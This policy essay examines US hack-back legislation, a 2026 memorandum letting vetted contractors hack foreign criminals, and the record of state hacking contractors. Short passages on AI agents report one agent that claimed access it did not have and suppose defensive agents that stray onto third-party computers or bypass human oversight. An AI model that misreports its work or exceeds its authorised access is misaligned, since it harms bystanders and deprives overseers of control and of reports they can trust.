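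Before acting, the defender had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for it to confirm receipt. The notice had to name the target, describe the breach, and explain how the defender would preserve evidence and protect other people's computers. The FBI did not have to approve the plan. Companies could ask for its advice under a two-year pilot scheme, but the bill set no deadline for an answer. Stanford University's internet law centre, CIS, asked in an analysis whether the notice might make the US government responsible for the hacking under international law.

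The bill also dealt with "intermediary" computers, which belong to someone else but which the attacker has used to launch or hide the attack. A company lost the defence if it:

- intentionally destroyed or disabled other people's data on someone else's computer;
- recklessly caused physical injury or financial loss;
- created a threat to public health or safety;
- intentionally did more on an intermediary computer than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack;
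- intentionally gained intrusive or remote access to an intermediary computer;
- intentionally caused a lasting and damaging disruption to someone's internet connection;
- affected a government computer or one holding national-security information.

Chesney found several gaps in this list. A company that accidentally destroyed a stranger's data would have kept its defence. The limits on intermediary computers were hard to reconcile with letting a victim stop an attack in progress, because attackers commonly work through such machines. An attacker could also have blocked a lawful hack-back by routing his attack through a government computer. But the bill was more cautious about lawsuits than the Lee–Burchett privateering bill of 2026, because its defence covered only criminal charges and it expressly let Americans sue a company that hacked them.

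Neither version reached a vote. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) predicted that the second would not, because none of its sponsors sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had to consider it first. The bill eventually had 18 cosponsors from both parties, but ProPublica's *H.R.3270* (2019) lists no action after its referral to a subcommittee, fifteen days after Graves introduced it. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had spoken against hacking back that April. In *Delegating Hacking Back*, Stener (2026) blames the failure on worries about attribution, foreign policy and immunity.

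Weak demand from business probably mattered too. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, writes for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that industry support has historically been muted. Most boards do not think fighting Russian or Iranian intelligence is their company's job, and are unwilling to take on the risk. The exceptions are mainly security firms that would sell the service. If large companies had wanted the bill, Graves could presumably have found a cosponsor on the right committee.

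### The argument for legalising it

Supporters of hack-back argue that the police cannot deal with most attacks, that the victim has the best evidence, that attackers who expect a response will attack less, and that sensible rules can limit the damage.

Few people dispute that the police lack capacity. According to the bills, the Justice Department prosecuted 153 computer-fraud cases in 2015 and 165 in 2017. Graves told CyberScoop in *Congress to take another stab at 'hack back' legislation* that hacked companies "have nowhere to turn". Critics object to hack-back as the remedy. Bailey counts more than 30 joint operations between government and companies since 2020, which suggests that companies can help without acting alone. Parker (2022), in *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work*, would have federal law enforcement decide case by case, and Stener would have victims turn to contractors under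 federal oversight.

The best reply from supporters of hack-back is that joint operations have not solved the problem, but hack-back would presumably have the same weakness. PostQuantum, which opposes private hacking, concedes that gangs rebuild their infrastructure within weeks of a successful takedown, and a company that hacks back also hits infrastructure. Companies cannot arrest anyone either, so the low number of prosecutions is a better argument for more investigators than for private break-ins.

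A victim often knows a lot about an attack. Raghavan and colleagues describe an email company whose security team has mapped a gang's servers and found a flaw in its ransomware tools that could release the victims' decryption keys. Such a company might know more than the police and be able to act sooner. The usual objection is that tracing an attack to a machine does not show who is behind it. PostQuantum compares an IP address to a lease on a machine that someone else may have rented, borrowed or stolen. Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace told CyberScoop that it is simple to make an attack look like someone else's.

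A company can stop an attack without knowing the attacker's name if it has the address of the machine the attack comes from, but that machine may belong to another victim. The bill forbade intrusive access to such intermediary computers, so a company that obeyed it would often have had to stop at the first hijacked machine. Under the bill's preamble, only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should act, but the operative sections included no test of whether a company qualified. Graves said he had considered a certification process and left the question for later.

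Deterrence is the weakest of the four premises. It requires the attacker to lose something he values, but Bailey points out that adversaries often use disposable infrastructure. If a hacker has rented or hijacked a server, retaliation mostly harms its owner. The hacker may also hit back. When the FBI disrupted a Chinese hacking campaign known as Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with junk traffic, and stopped only when they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues note that a private company's identity would not protect it in this way.

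A more modest claim is that hack-back could interrupt attackers and make their work harder, even if it does not deter them. That is plausible, but courts can already order such disruption, and the emergency order against Trickbot shows that they do not always need a full trial first. The case for hack-back is strongest while an attack is under way, because it would still be faster than going to court.

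Hacking back may also harm others. *The hack back bill in Congress is better than you'd expect* (2017), an early defence of the bill, called it "surprisingly well targeted", but careful rules do not prevent mistakes about what is running on a machine. Raghavan and colleagues warn that shared cloud computers carry this risk, as in the hypothetical hospital case.

Hack-back has also gone wrong in practice. Microsoft's 2013 takedown of the Citadel botnet drew criticism for collateral damage to third parties, according to DePeppe, who does not say how many were affected. Citadel was evidently the botnet that Raghavan and colleagues describe as having stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. If so, Microsoft harmed bystanders even though it had the FBI's cooperation and a civil seizure warrant. A company acting alone, in the middle of an attack, would probably do more harm.

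Supporters could respond by proposing to legalise fewer measures. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* separates beacons and intelligence gathering from attacks on a hacker's systems, and treats attacks as more a matter for the police or the military. The premise about narrow harm holds best for a law limited to beacons, which would pose little risk to third parties but would also do little to stop or deter anyone.

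Graves also argued that companies were already hacking back in a legal grey area and needed rules. If he was right, a notice requirement would have given the FBI useful information about companies willing to report themselves, but it would have done less about the others, which were already ignoring the CFAA.

### What AI agents change

AI strengthens the victim's case for hacking back in some respects. Raghavan and colleagues expect AI agents to respond to attacks far faster than human defenders, and they say AI has a clear edge at tasks such as searching gigabytes of logs for anomalies. An agent might find the attacker's server, and a flaw in it, during the attack. But the police can use the same agents. If one investigator with AI can do the work of several, the shortage of investigators that justifies private action should shrink. This inference depends on the police adopting the tools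 as quickly as companies do.

Agents also make it easier to break the law without noticing. In one scenario from Raghavan and colleagues, an attacker takes over a server inside a company's network. The company's agent treats the server as one more machine to test and begins countermeasures its owners approved in advance. The legal risk is low while the agent stays on the company's network, but if it follows the attacker onto a third party's computer, the company may be liable for unauthorised access. A human investigator would be more likely to notice the change and call a lawyer.

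Speed also increases the harm from misattribution, because an agent that misidentifies an attacker could act against hundreds of machines before anyone reads its first report. The agent in the 2025 campaign against foreign governments sometimes reported access it did not have, and a defending agent with the same fault could report an attacker it had not identified. Attackers could also plant false clues that lead the agent to a rival gang or a hospital. These risks are inferred from how agents and false flags work, not from a recorded case of automated hack-back.

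The notice rule in Graves's bill would work poorly for such an agent. If the agent had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge each notice, it would lose much of its speed advantage. If the FBI automated its replies, the agent could act at once, but no official would have looked at the plan.

Raghavan and colleagues recommend human supervision and records that let a company explain its agent's actions. They argue that an agent's autonomy does not protect the company from liability, which could fall on the network operator, the software developer and the organisation that deployed the agent. The CFAA may make some of these claims difficult because it rules out lawsuits under the statute for negligent software design. A bystander would probably struggle to use it against the agent's developer, though other laws might help. The statute also punishes intentional access, and a prosecutor would find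 intent harder to prove if no employee chose the computer that the agent entered.

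## Contractors under state direction: the United States programme of 2026

Under the memorandum of August 2026, a company that wants to hack foreign criminals must sign a contract with the US government and get written approval for each operation. The government's control over these operations depends on how carefully officials examine what they sign. The memorandum leaves most of the details of that scrutiny to procedures that two departments had to write afterwards.

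### How the policy took shape

In December 2025, people familiar with a draft of the new national cyber strategy told Bloomberg that the White House wanted companies to help attack foreign adversaries. *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), Insurance Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg story, reported that the plan covered state-sponsored hackers as well as criminals. Under the plan, the government would "unleash" private businesses as it punished adversaries who broke into critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks.

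The strategy came out on 6 March 2026. Some reports had suggested that it might let companies hack back, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). It did not go that far. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that the strategy offered companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks but did not expressly authorise them to carry out operations.

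Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then seemed to rule the idea out. He said he was "not talking about" companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. Companies would help by telling the government about the threats they faced. Contractors had evidently expected to do more than that. Defense One (2026) spoke to them around a large security conference in March and reported that firms were already bidding for offensive work, although many were unsure where defence ended and offence began.

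The memorandum of 12 August authorises participating companies to conduct both surveillance and effects operations. Either the policy changed after Cairncross spoke that spring, or he had meant only that companies would not run campaigns of their own. The second reading is possible because every operation under the memorandum counts as the government's. Still, few people who heard him would have expected such a programme by August.

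The December plan also included state-sponsored hackers, but the memorandum covers only foreign criminal groups. The White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), justifies the policy by citing the money these groups take from Americans.

### Joining the programme

The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force against international criminal groups. Two executive directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Each participating company signs a contract with one of the two departments.

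Only private American companies can join. The directors had to set minimum standards for technical skill, site security, staff vetting and "proven performance of cyber operations". An American company that has broken into foreign computers without government backing has probably committed a crime, so the firms best placed to prove their experience are those that already hack for the government or supply its hackers. Cooper and Chertoff expect most candidates to be established defence and intelligence contractors, along with newer specialist firms. The memorandum also calls for rules that let in small companies as well as large ones.

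The departments can choose whether to require a company to post a bond or put money in escrow, whereas the bond of 1812 was compulsory. If they do require it, the sum must be at least $1 million. A company that breaches its contract forfeits the money, but nothing in the memorandum directs any of it to third parties the company has harmed. A $1 million bond would be a much greater burden on a start-up like Twenty than on a large defence contractor. The departments can ask for more, so they could set the sum according to a company's size or the risk of its operations.

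The directors must re-evaluate each company at least once a year. A company that expects to earn money from the programme for years may care more about this review than about the bond.

### From a lead to a written order

The memorandum sets out the main steps of an operation, although a classified annex governs part of the workflow.

1. *The company collects leads.* It may sign commercial agreements with other private firms, which can pass on threat information gathered in their normal business. It may also sign agreements with federal, state, local and tribal agencies. It must disclose its agreements to the centre.
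2. *The company proposes an operation.* It submits an "operations package" on a standard template, which identifies the target and presumably describes the method.
3. *Other agencies check for conflicts.* This is deconfliction, the process of making sure that one operation does not disturb another agency's or an ally's. The State, Treasury and War departments take part, as do the intelligence agencies and federal police.
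4. *Government lawyers check the legal limits.* The Justice Department reviews activity that is directed at Americans or otherwise raises questions under the Constitution, federal law or international law. Any necessary court order has to come before approval.
5. *The directors approve and direct the operation in writing.* Each director can approve operations for his or her own department after coordinating with the other. The procedures must also make the directors review every package. It is not quite clear whether one signature is enough.
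6. *The company acts and reports back.* If it finds that it has gone beyond the approved limits, it must stop, carry out "minimization" (limiting what it keeps or shares of information it should not have collected) and notify the centre immediately. The centre then tells the Justice Department.

The first step gives private customers a way to influence the choice of targets. A bank that has lost money to a gang still may not hack the gang, but it could sign an agreement with a participating company and share what its security team knows. The company could then propose an operation against that gang. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that firms that do not want to do any hacking themselves may prefer this role. The arrangement is close to Stener's proposal that victims turn to contractors under federal oversight, and it is much safer than letting the bank strike back alone. However, the memorandum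 does not make clear whether the bank could also pay the company. If it could, wealthy victims might have considerable influence over which criminals the government pursues.

The duty to stop applies whenever a company exceeds what the directors approved, but the examples in the text all involve an American person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American person or company controls. Foreign bystanders have to rely on the limits that the directors write into each approval.

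Suppose the firm in the hospital case proposes to disable the ransomware group's rented server. If an American company owns the cloud service, the shared machine may count as a system under American control, even though it is in a third country, and the legal review should catch the problem before anyone acts. If the cloud company is foreign, that safeguard does not apply. The directors would then have to think to ask who else uses the machine, and the firm would have to find out.

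### Which targets and which effects

A legitimate target is any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists ransomware, phishing, fraud, sextortion and impersonation scams as common examples. Such crime also includes economic espionage, which governments often carry out.

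Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a group is not state-run "unless clear intelligence exists establishing such connection". If the evidence of state control is mixed, they must therefore treat the group as merely criminal, which widens the range of targets. The range is wider still because the memorandum excludes only groups "wholly" under state direction. A gang that steals mostly for itself but sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service remains a target, even if Washington knows about the arrangement.

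The practical reason for such a presumption is that governments that use criminals as proxies hide the connection. A rule that required proof of independence would protect almost every gang in a country whose government tolerates hackers. Cooper and Chertoff think the rule was probably written with such proxies in mind, and that it may even be a sign that disrupting them is a priority. But officials who are unsure whether a group is independent must also lean towards treating it as a legitimate target. DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that criminals and the state are particularly hard to separate in Russia.

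The limit on effects is firmer. The directors may not approve an operation with a "Critical Outcome", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Much serious harm falls outside this definition. An operation that ruined a foreign business without hurting anyone would probably not count. Nor would one that carried a small chance of many deaths, because the test is whether harm is likely. The directors would also not judge deaths to be likely if nobody had discovered that a hospital shared the target server.

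A company that comes to believe an approved operation may have a Critical Outcome must notify the centre at once. The memorandum requires a company to stop an operation that exceeds its limits, but it does not state that requirement here. The procedures could add it, and it would be strange if they did not. Cooper and Chertoff also find it unclear whether someone more senior than the directors could approve such an operation or whether nobody can.

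### AI agents in the text

The memorandum neither mentions nor excludes AI agents. It refers to automation only once, when it instructs the centre to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as encouraging automation and warn that using agents makes a company more likely to exceed an operation's approved limits and lose its bond. However, the instruction concerns the government's own administration. It might cover software that sorts proposals or checks them for conflicts with other operations, but it does not call for companies to automate their hacking.

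The text does not forbid them to do so either. A company could get approval to use an agent by describing that use in its package, and the memorandum does not expressly require the package to mention the agent. The standards for admission cover staff, premises and past performance. They also allow for "other factors", so the directors could add tests of a company's AI models.

Some of the rules are poorly suited to AI agents. A company has to stop when it "discovers" that it has gone too far, which makes sense if an employee is watching each command. An agent working through hundreds of machines overnight might exceed its limits long before an employee reads its log. The directors could require live monitoring, or make the agent pause before it enters any machine that the approval does not name, though pausing would slow it down considerably.

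### The exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A president cannot repeal the CFAA, so the programme must fit within the Act's exception for any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law-enforcement or intelligence agency. The memorandum uses nearly the same words, placing the programme within the "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" of federal law enforcement.

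The legal theory relies on the exception protecting an activity without specifying who must carry it out. If the Justice Department approves an operation, directs it in writing and supervises it, the operation is arguably the department's own, even though a company's employee types the commands. The contract, written approval and supervision therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because without them the company would be breaking into a computer illegally.

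No court has squarely decided whether the exception protects a private firm in this position. Cooper and Chertoff explain that judges have had little occasion to decide how far the exception reaches. The military and the National Security Agency have carried out many hacking operations abroad, but for purposes other than law enforcement. When federal police disrupt a criminal network, they usually have a court order or work with foreign partners who are acting in their own countries.

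The requirement that an operation be "lawfully authorized" could be a problem, because the exception lifts the CFAA's ban without empowering an agency to act. The power to disable a server in another country has to come from some other law, and the memorandum refers only to the government's "lawful authorities". Cooper and Chertoff think these could support criminal and national-security investigations, botnet takedowns and the removal of malware, but they consider it an open question whether a judge would have to approve. Surveillance fits the exception more easily than destruction does, because wiping a gang's server is hard to describe as investigating it. The government would presumably have to call the operation protective.

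The theory also depends on real government supervision. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an AI agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight would by definition be operating outside that supervision, and the company would then have a much weaker claim that the agent's break-in was the Justice Department's activity. A firm using agents therefore has a legal reason, besides any technical one, to keep them under close control.

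The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for an operation the department itself had approved. A test of the theory would more likely come from a lawsuit, or from prosecutors under a later administration who read the exception differently. Even a complete victory in an American court would settle only the question of federal law, because state and foreign hacking laws would still apply.

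### The Senate's access-only pilot

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 includes a smaller pilot scheme, limited to access operations under Cyber Command. A firm might spend a year getting into a network, but the government would decide whether to disrupt anything and would carry out any disruption itself.

The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense would draw the line here, which gives companies the most labour-intensive part of the work. The memorandum's programme goes further by allowing companies to disrupt and destroy. But the pilot's contractors might find themselves inside a foreign government's networks, which the memorandum places off limits, because Cyber Command prepares for conflict with other states.

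The pilot would also have a different legal basis. The CFAA's exception names law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but not the armed forces, so it less clearly protects a company working for Cyber Command. However, Congress would establish the pilot by statute, and it can grant the permission that a president can only infer from existing law.

The bill ran into difficulties unrelated to hacking. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July in protest at the war in Iran. On 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, with a plan to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. The pilot was still a proposal at that point, and to become law it had to pass the Senate and survive negotiations between the two chambers.

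### Would companies add capacity?

The case for both schemes is that the government has more targets than its own hackers can attack. According to the memorandum, the private sector has "scale, speed, and capacity" and the government has underused it. Lin argues persuasively that Cyber Command cannot break into everything a president might want to attack, but this supports the Senate's pilot better than the memorandum, which gives Cyber Command no work. The equivalent argument for the memorandum is that the police cannot keep up with internet crime.

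The programme depends on private firms choosing to join. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that the companies able to act at scale will do so, because their executives are unlikely to accept poorly defined legal and operational risks. A cloud provider or large security company would be putting customers and staff around the world at risk for a contract that might bring in little money. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), published by the think tank CSIS a week after the announcement, similarly concluded that the memorandum lacked key details that would "make or break the effort".

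If Bailey is right, the programme will mostly attract specialist contractors, many of whom already sell tools and expertise to the government. Moving them from supplying exploits to running operations would be useful but would add fewer people than the official language implies. But a small firm whose AI agents do most of the work might run as many operations as a large company could with human hackers, and it would have less to lose by joining.

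The government would then face a shortage of reviewers. The directors must examine every package, and several other agencies have to check it for conflicts. If the directors approved ten packages every working day, which would leave little time for each, they would authorise about 2,500 operations a year. That could still do a lot of good, since one gang's server may be responsible for thousands of complaints. But companies can increase the number of proposals much faster than the government can add experienced officials who understand them. Eventually the directors would have to let proposals wait, spend less time on each, or rely on software to help them decide.

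In 2018 the first Trump administration scrapped Presidential Policy Directive 20, an elaborate system for coordinating cyber operations between agencies, so that military commanders could act more freely. Cooper and Chertoff see the new deconfliction rules as a possible admission that the government needs to move more slowly if it wants private firms to help it do more.

Companies can also add capacity without hacking. In November 2026 the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced a Threat Disruption Center, which shares information with technology companies so that they can block payments to scammers, take down websites and close accounts under their own terms of service. Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, reports that the centre had already acted against more than 1,600 scam websites and added over 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a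 screening network. These figures come from TRM Labs, which supplies technology to the centre, and they count actions taken rather than measure how much fraud was prevented. The centre's work also cannot reach servers whose owners refuse to cooperate, and the case for the hacking programme is strongest for those servers. For many ordinary scams, though, closing an account is likely to be quicker than getting an operation approved.

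### Contracting or privateering?

News coverage soon settled on the second description. Hardy notes that CNN called the participants "cyber privateers". Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) calls them contractors. The table compares a participating company with a contractor who works inside a government operation and with a privateer of 1812.

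| | Contractor inside a government operation | Participating company | Privateer of 1812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suggests the target | The agency | Usually the company | The captain, within one named enemy |
| Who approves each attack | The agency | A programme director, in writing | Nobody in advance |
| What the permission covers | The agency's plan | One operation | A cruise of several months |
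| How the firm earns money | A fee under its contract | Not yet settled | A share of what it captures |
| Financial security | Depends on the contract | At least $1 million, if the department asks for it | $5,000 or $10,000 |

Officials decide whether to attack, which makes the participating company a contractor in the most important respect. It has no general licence, and an official can refuse any of its proposals. Cooper and Chertoff also place the programme much closer to traditional defence contracting than to hack-back. The programme resembles privateering in that the company starts the process, looking for criminals worth proposing as a privateer looked for ships worth taking. Officials will therefore not see targets that no company found attractive enough to propose.

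The memorandum does not specify how the government will pay companies, although payment will affect which operations they find attractive. It offers no share of seized money. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the Antideficiency Act generally stops federal employees from accepting free services, so the departments will probably set out payment terms when they invite companies to apply. A fee for time worked would make the programme ordinary contracting, except that companies would take an unusual amount of initiative. A fee for each server disabled, or a percentage of recovered cryptocurrency, would bring back the piecework incentives of privateering and give companies a reason to propose many easy operations and play down the risks. Under the August 2026 text the programme is contracting, but a payment clause could change that without any amendment to the memorandum.

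### What had happened by December 2026

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to agree the operating procedures. No operation may be approved unless it complies with these procedures, so the programme cannot lawfully begin without them. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to fill the leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies.

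By early December there was no public report that the departments had issued the procedures, admitted a company or approved an operation. They may have done some of this without announcing it, since part of the workflow is classified and a gang that knows it is a target will move its servers. A status report is due to the National Cyber Director and the President's homeland security adviser by 8 February 2027, 180 days after the memorandum. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress.

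## How existing state hacking contractors have behaved

The American programme has no public track record, but other governments have used private hackers for years. *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (Deibert, 2026) lists Russia, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates as countries that outsource hacking to companies, mostly for espionage so far. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that traces spyware, and firmly opposes private operations. Outsiders know about these companies mainly from leaked files, criminal charges and examinations of hacked phones. Leaked files can show a firm's routine work, while an indictment is one government's accusation, often against people who will never stand trial.

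| Firm or group | Client | Main evidence | State control | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Chinese police, state security and military | Leaked files (2024), US indictment (2025) | Vetting and contracts | Hacked on speculation; lost its records |
| NTC Vulkan | Russian military and security services | Leaked files (2023) | Contracts for tools | Lost its records |
| Yahoo hackers | Russia's security service, the FSB | US indictment (2017) | Two FSB officers | One also stole for himself |
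| ITSecTeam and Mersad | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | US indictment (2016) | Little known | Attacked banks; one employee got into a dam's control system |
| DarkMatter | United Arab Emirates | Deal with US prosecutors (2021), press reports | Emirati officials set targets | Spied on Americans and dissidents |
| NSO Group | Many governments | Examinations of hacked phones | Israeli export licences | Clients spied on journalists and opponents |
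| Trenchant | United States and allies | Guilty plea (2025) | Security rules for defence contractors | Its manager sold exploits to a Russian broker |

### Hacking on speculation

On 16 February 2024 someone posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, price lists, staff chats and samples of stolen data. The company never confirmed that they were genuine, but Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that two employees told the Associated Press they were, and that technical details matched attacks researchers had already traced. One researcher who compared the possible leakers thought a vengeful former employee was the most likely.

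*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes how an i-Soon job was supposed to run. The client would name a target and the information it wanted. i-Soon would then study the target's defences, plan the operation, assemble a team and tools, copy the data, and give the client technical help afterwards. The company advertised a staff of about 70 for this work.

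The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (March 2025) alleges that the contractor i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and police ministries and billed them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the indictment, it charged extra to analyse the contents. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) describes contracts in which police and military clients asked for the contents of particular email accounts. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry sold for $55,000, and data from other ministries sold for less.

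Prosecutors allege that i-Soon also sometimes hacked on its own initiative, then tried to sell the results to different bureaus. The leaked chats support this. BfV found that staff sent clients samples of stolen files, and clients could then buy the full set or decline. One sample, from a Kazakh telecommunications company, was 820 gigabytes. In another chat, staff discussed an offer of data about NATO's Secretary General, which clients did not want. If the data was genuine, i-Soon had risked a diplomatic dispute over something it could not sell. One employee broke into a university that was not on the target list, and his supervisor dismissed it as an accident.

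i-Soon's finances explain much of this behavior. Its staff complained about low pay, competition was intense, and buyers for stolen data were hard to find. Like privateers, its hackers did piecework, so they had reason to break into an interesting network even if no client had asked them to. Having many clients made the problem worse. The indictment describes bureaus that sometimes operated independently of one another, so a firm turned away by one could try the next.

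Freelancers may have had even more freedom. In a separate indictment, US prosecutors charged Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai with hacking for profit. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that such hackers sometimes chose their own targets, then sold the information to Chinese government clients. Yin allegedly told a colleague that he preferred American targets and hoped a big one would earn him enough to buy a car. The US Treasury had already sanctioned him over a break-in that reached at least 400 of its computers.

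These charges remain allegations, and the ten defendants in the i-Soon case were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The leak makes the central claim more credible, although prosecutors may have relied on the leaked files.

The Chinese state exercised some control over i-Soon. The company held certificates for classified work and kept a list of employees who handled confidential material, noting any family or contacts they had overseas. According to BfV, it also had to supply at least five new software flaws a year as a partner of a state vulnerability database. These rules protected the state's secrets and added to its supply of exploits, but the published analyses contain no evidence that they limited whom i-Soon could hack. BfV describes a market in which firms can apparently act "without control". After the leak, the government made data about its contracts a state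 secret, which may prevent another embarrassment but does not prevent unauthorised break-ins.

The American memorandum requires written approval for each operation, a rule i-Soon apparently did not have. i-Soon's record is a good argument for keeping that rule and for not paying companies per inbox or server.

### Criminals and front companies

Some Russian officials have recruited hackers who were already criminals. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and paying two hackers to break into email accounts. The group had stolen data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The FBI already wanted one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, for earlier crimes. According to the indictment, the officers used him instead of arresting him, and he searched Yahoo users' messages for credit card and gift card numbers. Only one of the four, a hacker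 living in Canada, appeared in an American court, where he pleaded guilty.

An intelligence service can save money by offering a hacker protection from arrest, but he still has to make a living. A service that relies on this arrangement has to tolerate some ordinary crime, and the hacker has reason to keep stealing as long as the service finds him useful.

NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company, worked much more conventionally. In 2023 a group of news organisations reported on thousands of pages of its internal documents, which an anonymous source had leaked in anger at the invasion of Ukraine. The documents describe tools ordered by Russian military and security agencies, including a system for finding weak points in networks and a training programme for attacks on railways and other infrastructure. The journalists could not establish whether anyone had used the tools in a real attack. Vulkan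 apparently followed its clients' orders, so its case offers little evidence that firms selling offensive tools to states turn to crime.

Iranian contractors provide a rare documented case of effects operations, which disrupt or damage systems. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven employees of two companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, with flooding 46 organisations, mostly banks, with junk traffic on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Prosecutors also accused one of the seven of breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York State. He could not have opened the dam's gate remotely, because workers had disconnected it for maintenance. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine people linked to another Iranian firm, the Mabna Institute, with stealing university research for the Guards and selling some of it to private customers in Iran.

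It is often unclear how independent the Iranian firms are. In 2024 US authorities described two others, Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik and Dadeh Afzar Arman, as fronts for the Guards' cyber command. A front company may do exactly what its commanders want, so its attacks are better evidence of the state's intentions than of the dangers of the profit motive.

### Deniability

Private firms also make it easier for a government to deny its part. US prosecutors allege that China's ministries used companies in a way that obscured their involvement, and BfV also says that outsourcing makes attacks harder to trace. A Chinese embassy spokesman suggested the i-Soon charges were a "smear" and called for conclusions based on evidence (Fortune, 2025).

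Such denials do not always stop other governments from assigning responsibility. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into major American telephone companies and other networks around the world. In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries linked the campaign to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. They said the companies supplied products and services to China's military and state security ministry. But the agencies published little about what each company had done, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firms chose targets themselves or exceeded their orders.

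Contractors may even make it harder for a state to deny its role in the long run, because a business has to record what it sells and who owes it money. i-Soon's contract books listed the end users, purchase prices and services, according to BfV. Some contract titles were vague, such as "Technical Cooperation Agreement", but the entries as a whole made the state's role much clearer than a trace of malicious code could have.

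### When clients misuse the tools

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. Governments delegate relatively little to NSO because they decide whom to spy on. Israel's defence ministry must license exports, which gives it a say in who buys Pegasus but not control over each buyer's targets.

NSO and its competitors market their products for fighting crime and terrorism. Over about 15 years, the Citizen Lab and other groups have found governments using such tools against journalists, lawyers, human rights advocates and political opponents. Clients also used NSO's Pegasus spyware against US officials stationed abroad. The customers chose these improper targets, so the evidence is at least as damaging to government agencies as to private firms.

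The companies still had choices, and Deibert says some continued to support repeat offenders such as Mexico and Saudi Arabia. NSO built a network of front companies and brokers to sell to Mexican agencies, and some of the officials involved had faced corruption charges. Another spyware maker, Intellexa, marketed its products in Sudan. A firm that depends on government contracts has little incentive to cut off a paying client, even if outsiders have repeatedly documented abuse. Some of the legal pressure on NSO came from a lawsuit by WhatsApp, whose service NSO had used to reach phones.

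A firm that sells to governments might follow their instructions and still take part in serious abuse. Written approval from an official protects people only if that official is willing to refuse improper targets.

### Leaked tools and exposed clients

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence company L3Harris that finds software flaws and builds exploits. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had stolen eight exploit components meant only for the US government and select allies, and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he signed contracts with the broker that promised further payments for technical support. The thefts cost his employer $35 million.

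Uren (2025) notes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams was in charge when Trenchant investigated a suspected leak. Williams fired a researcher, who later said he had been a scapegoat. The episode strongly supports having the client agency, or someone else outside the firm, investigate suspected leaks.

The US Treasury said the broker, Operation Zero, resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk. The tools may have spread much further. In March 2026 researchers described Coruna, a toolkit that uses more than 20 flaws to break into iPhones running older software. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) traces Coruna from a customer of a surveillance company to suspected Russian spies, who planted it on Ukrainian websites. A criminal group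 then used it to steal cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers.

Schneier (2026) reports in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Schneier suspects that a Trenchant employee sold it to Russia. That would fit the Williams case, but the Justice Department has not said which exploits Williams sold.

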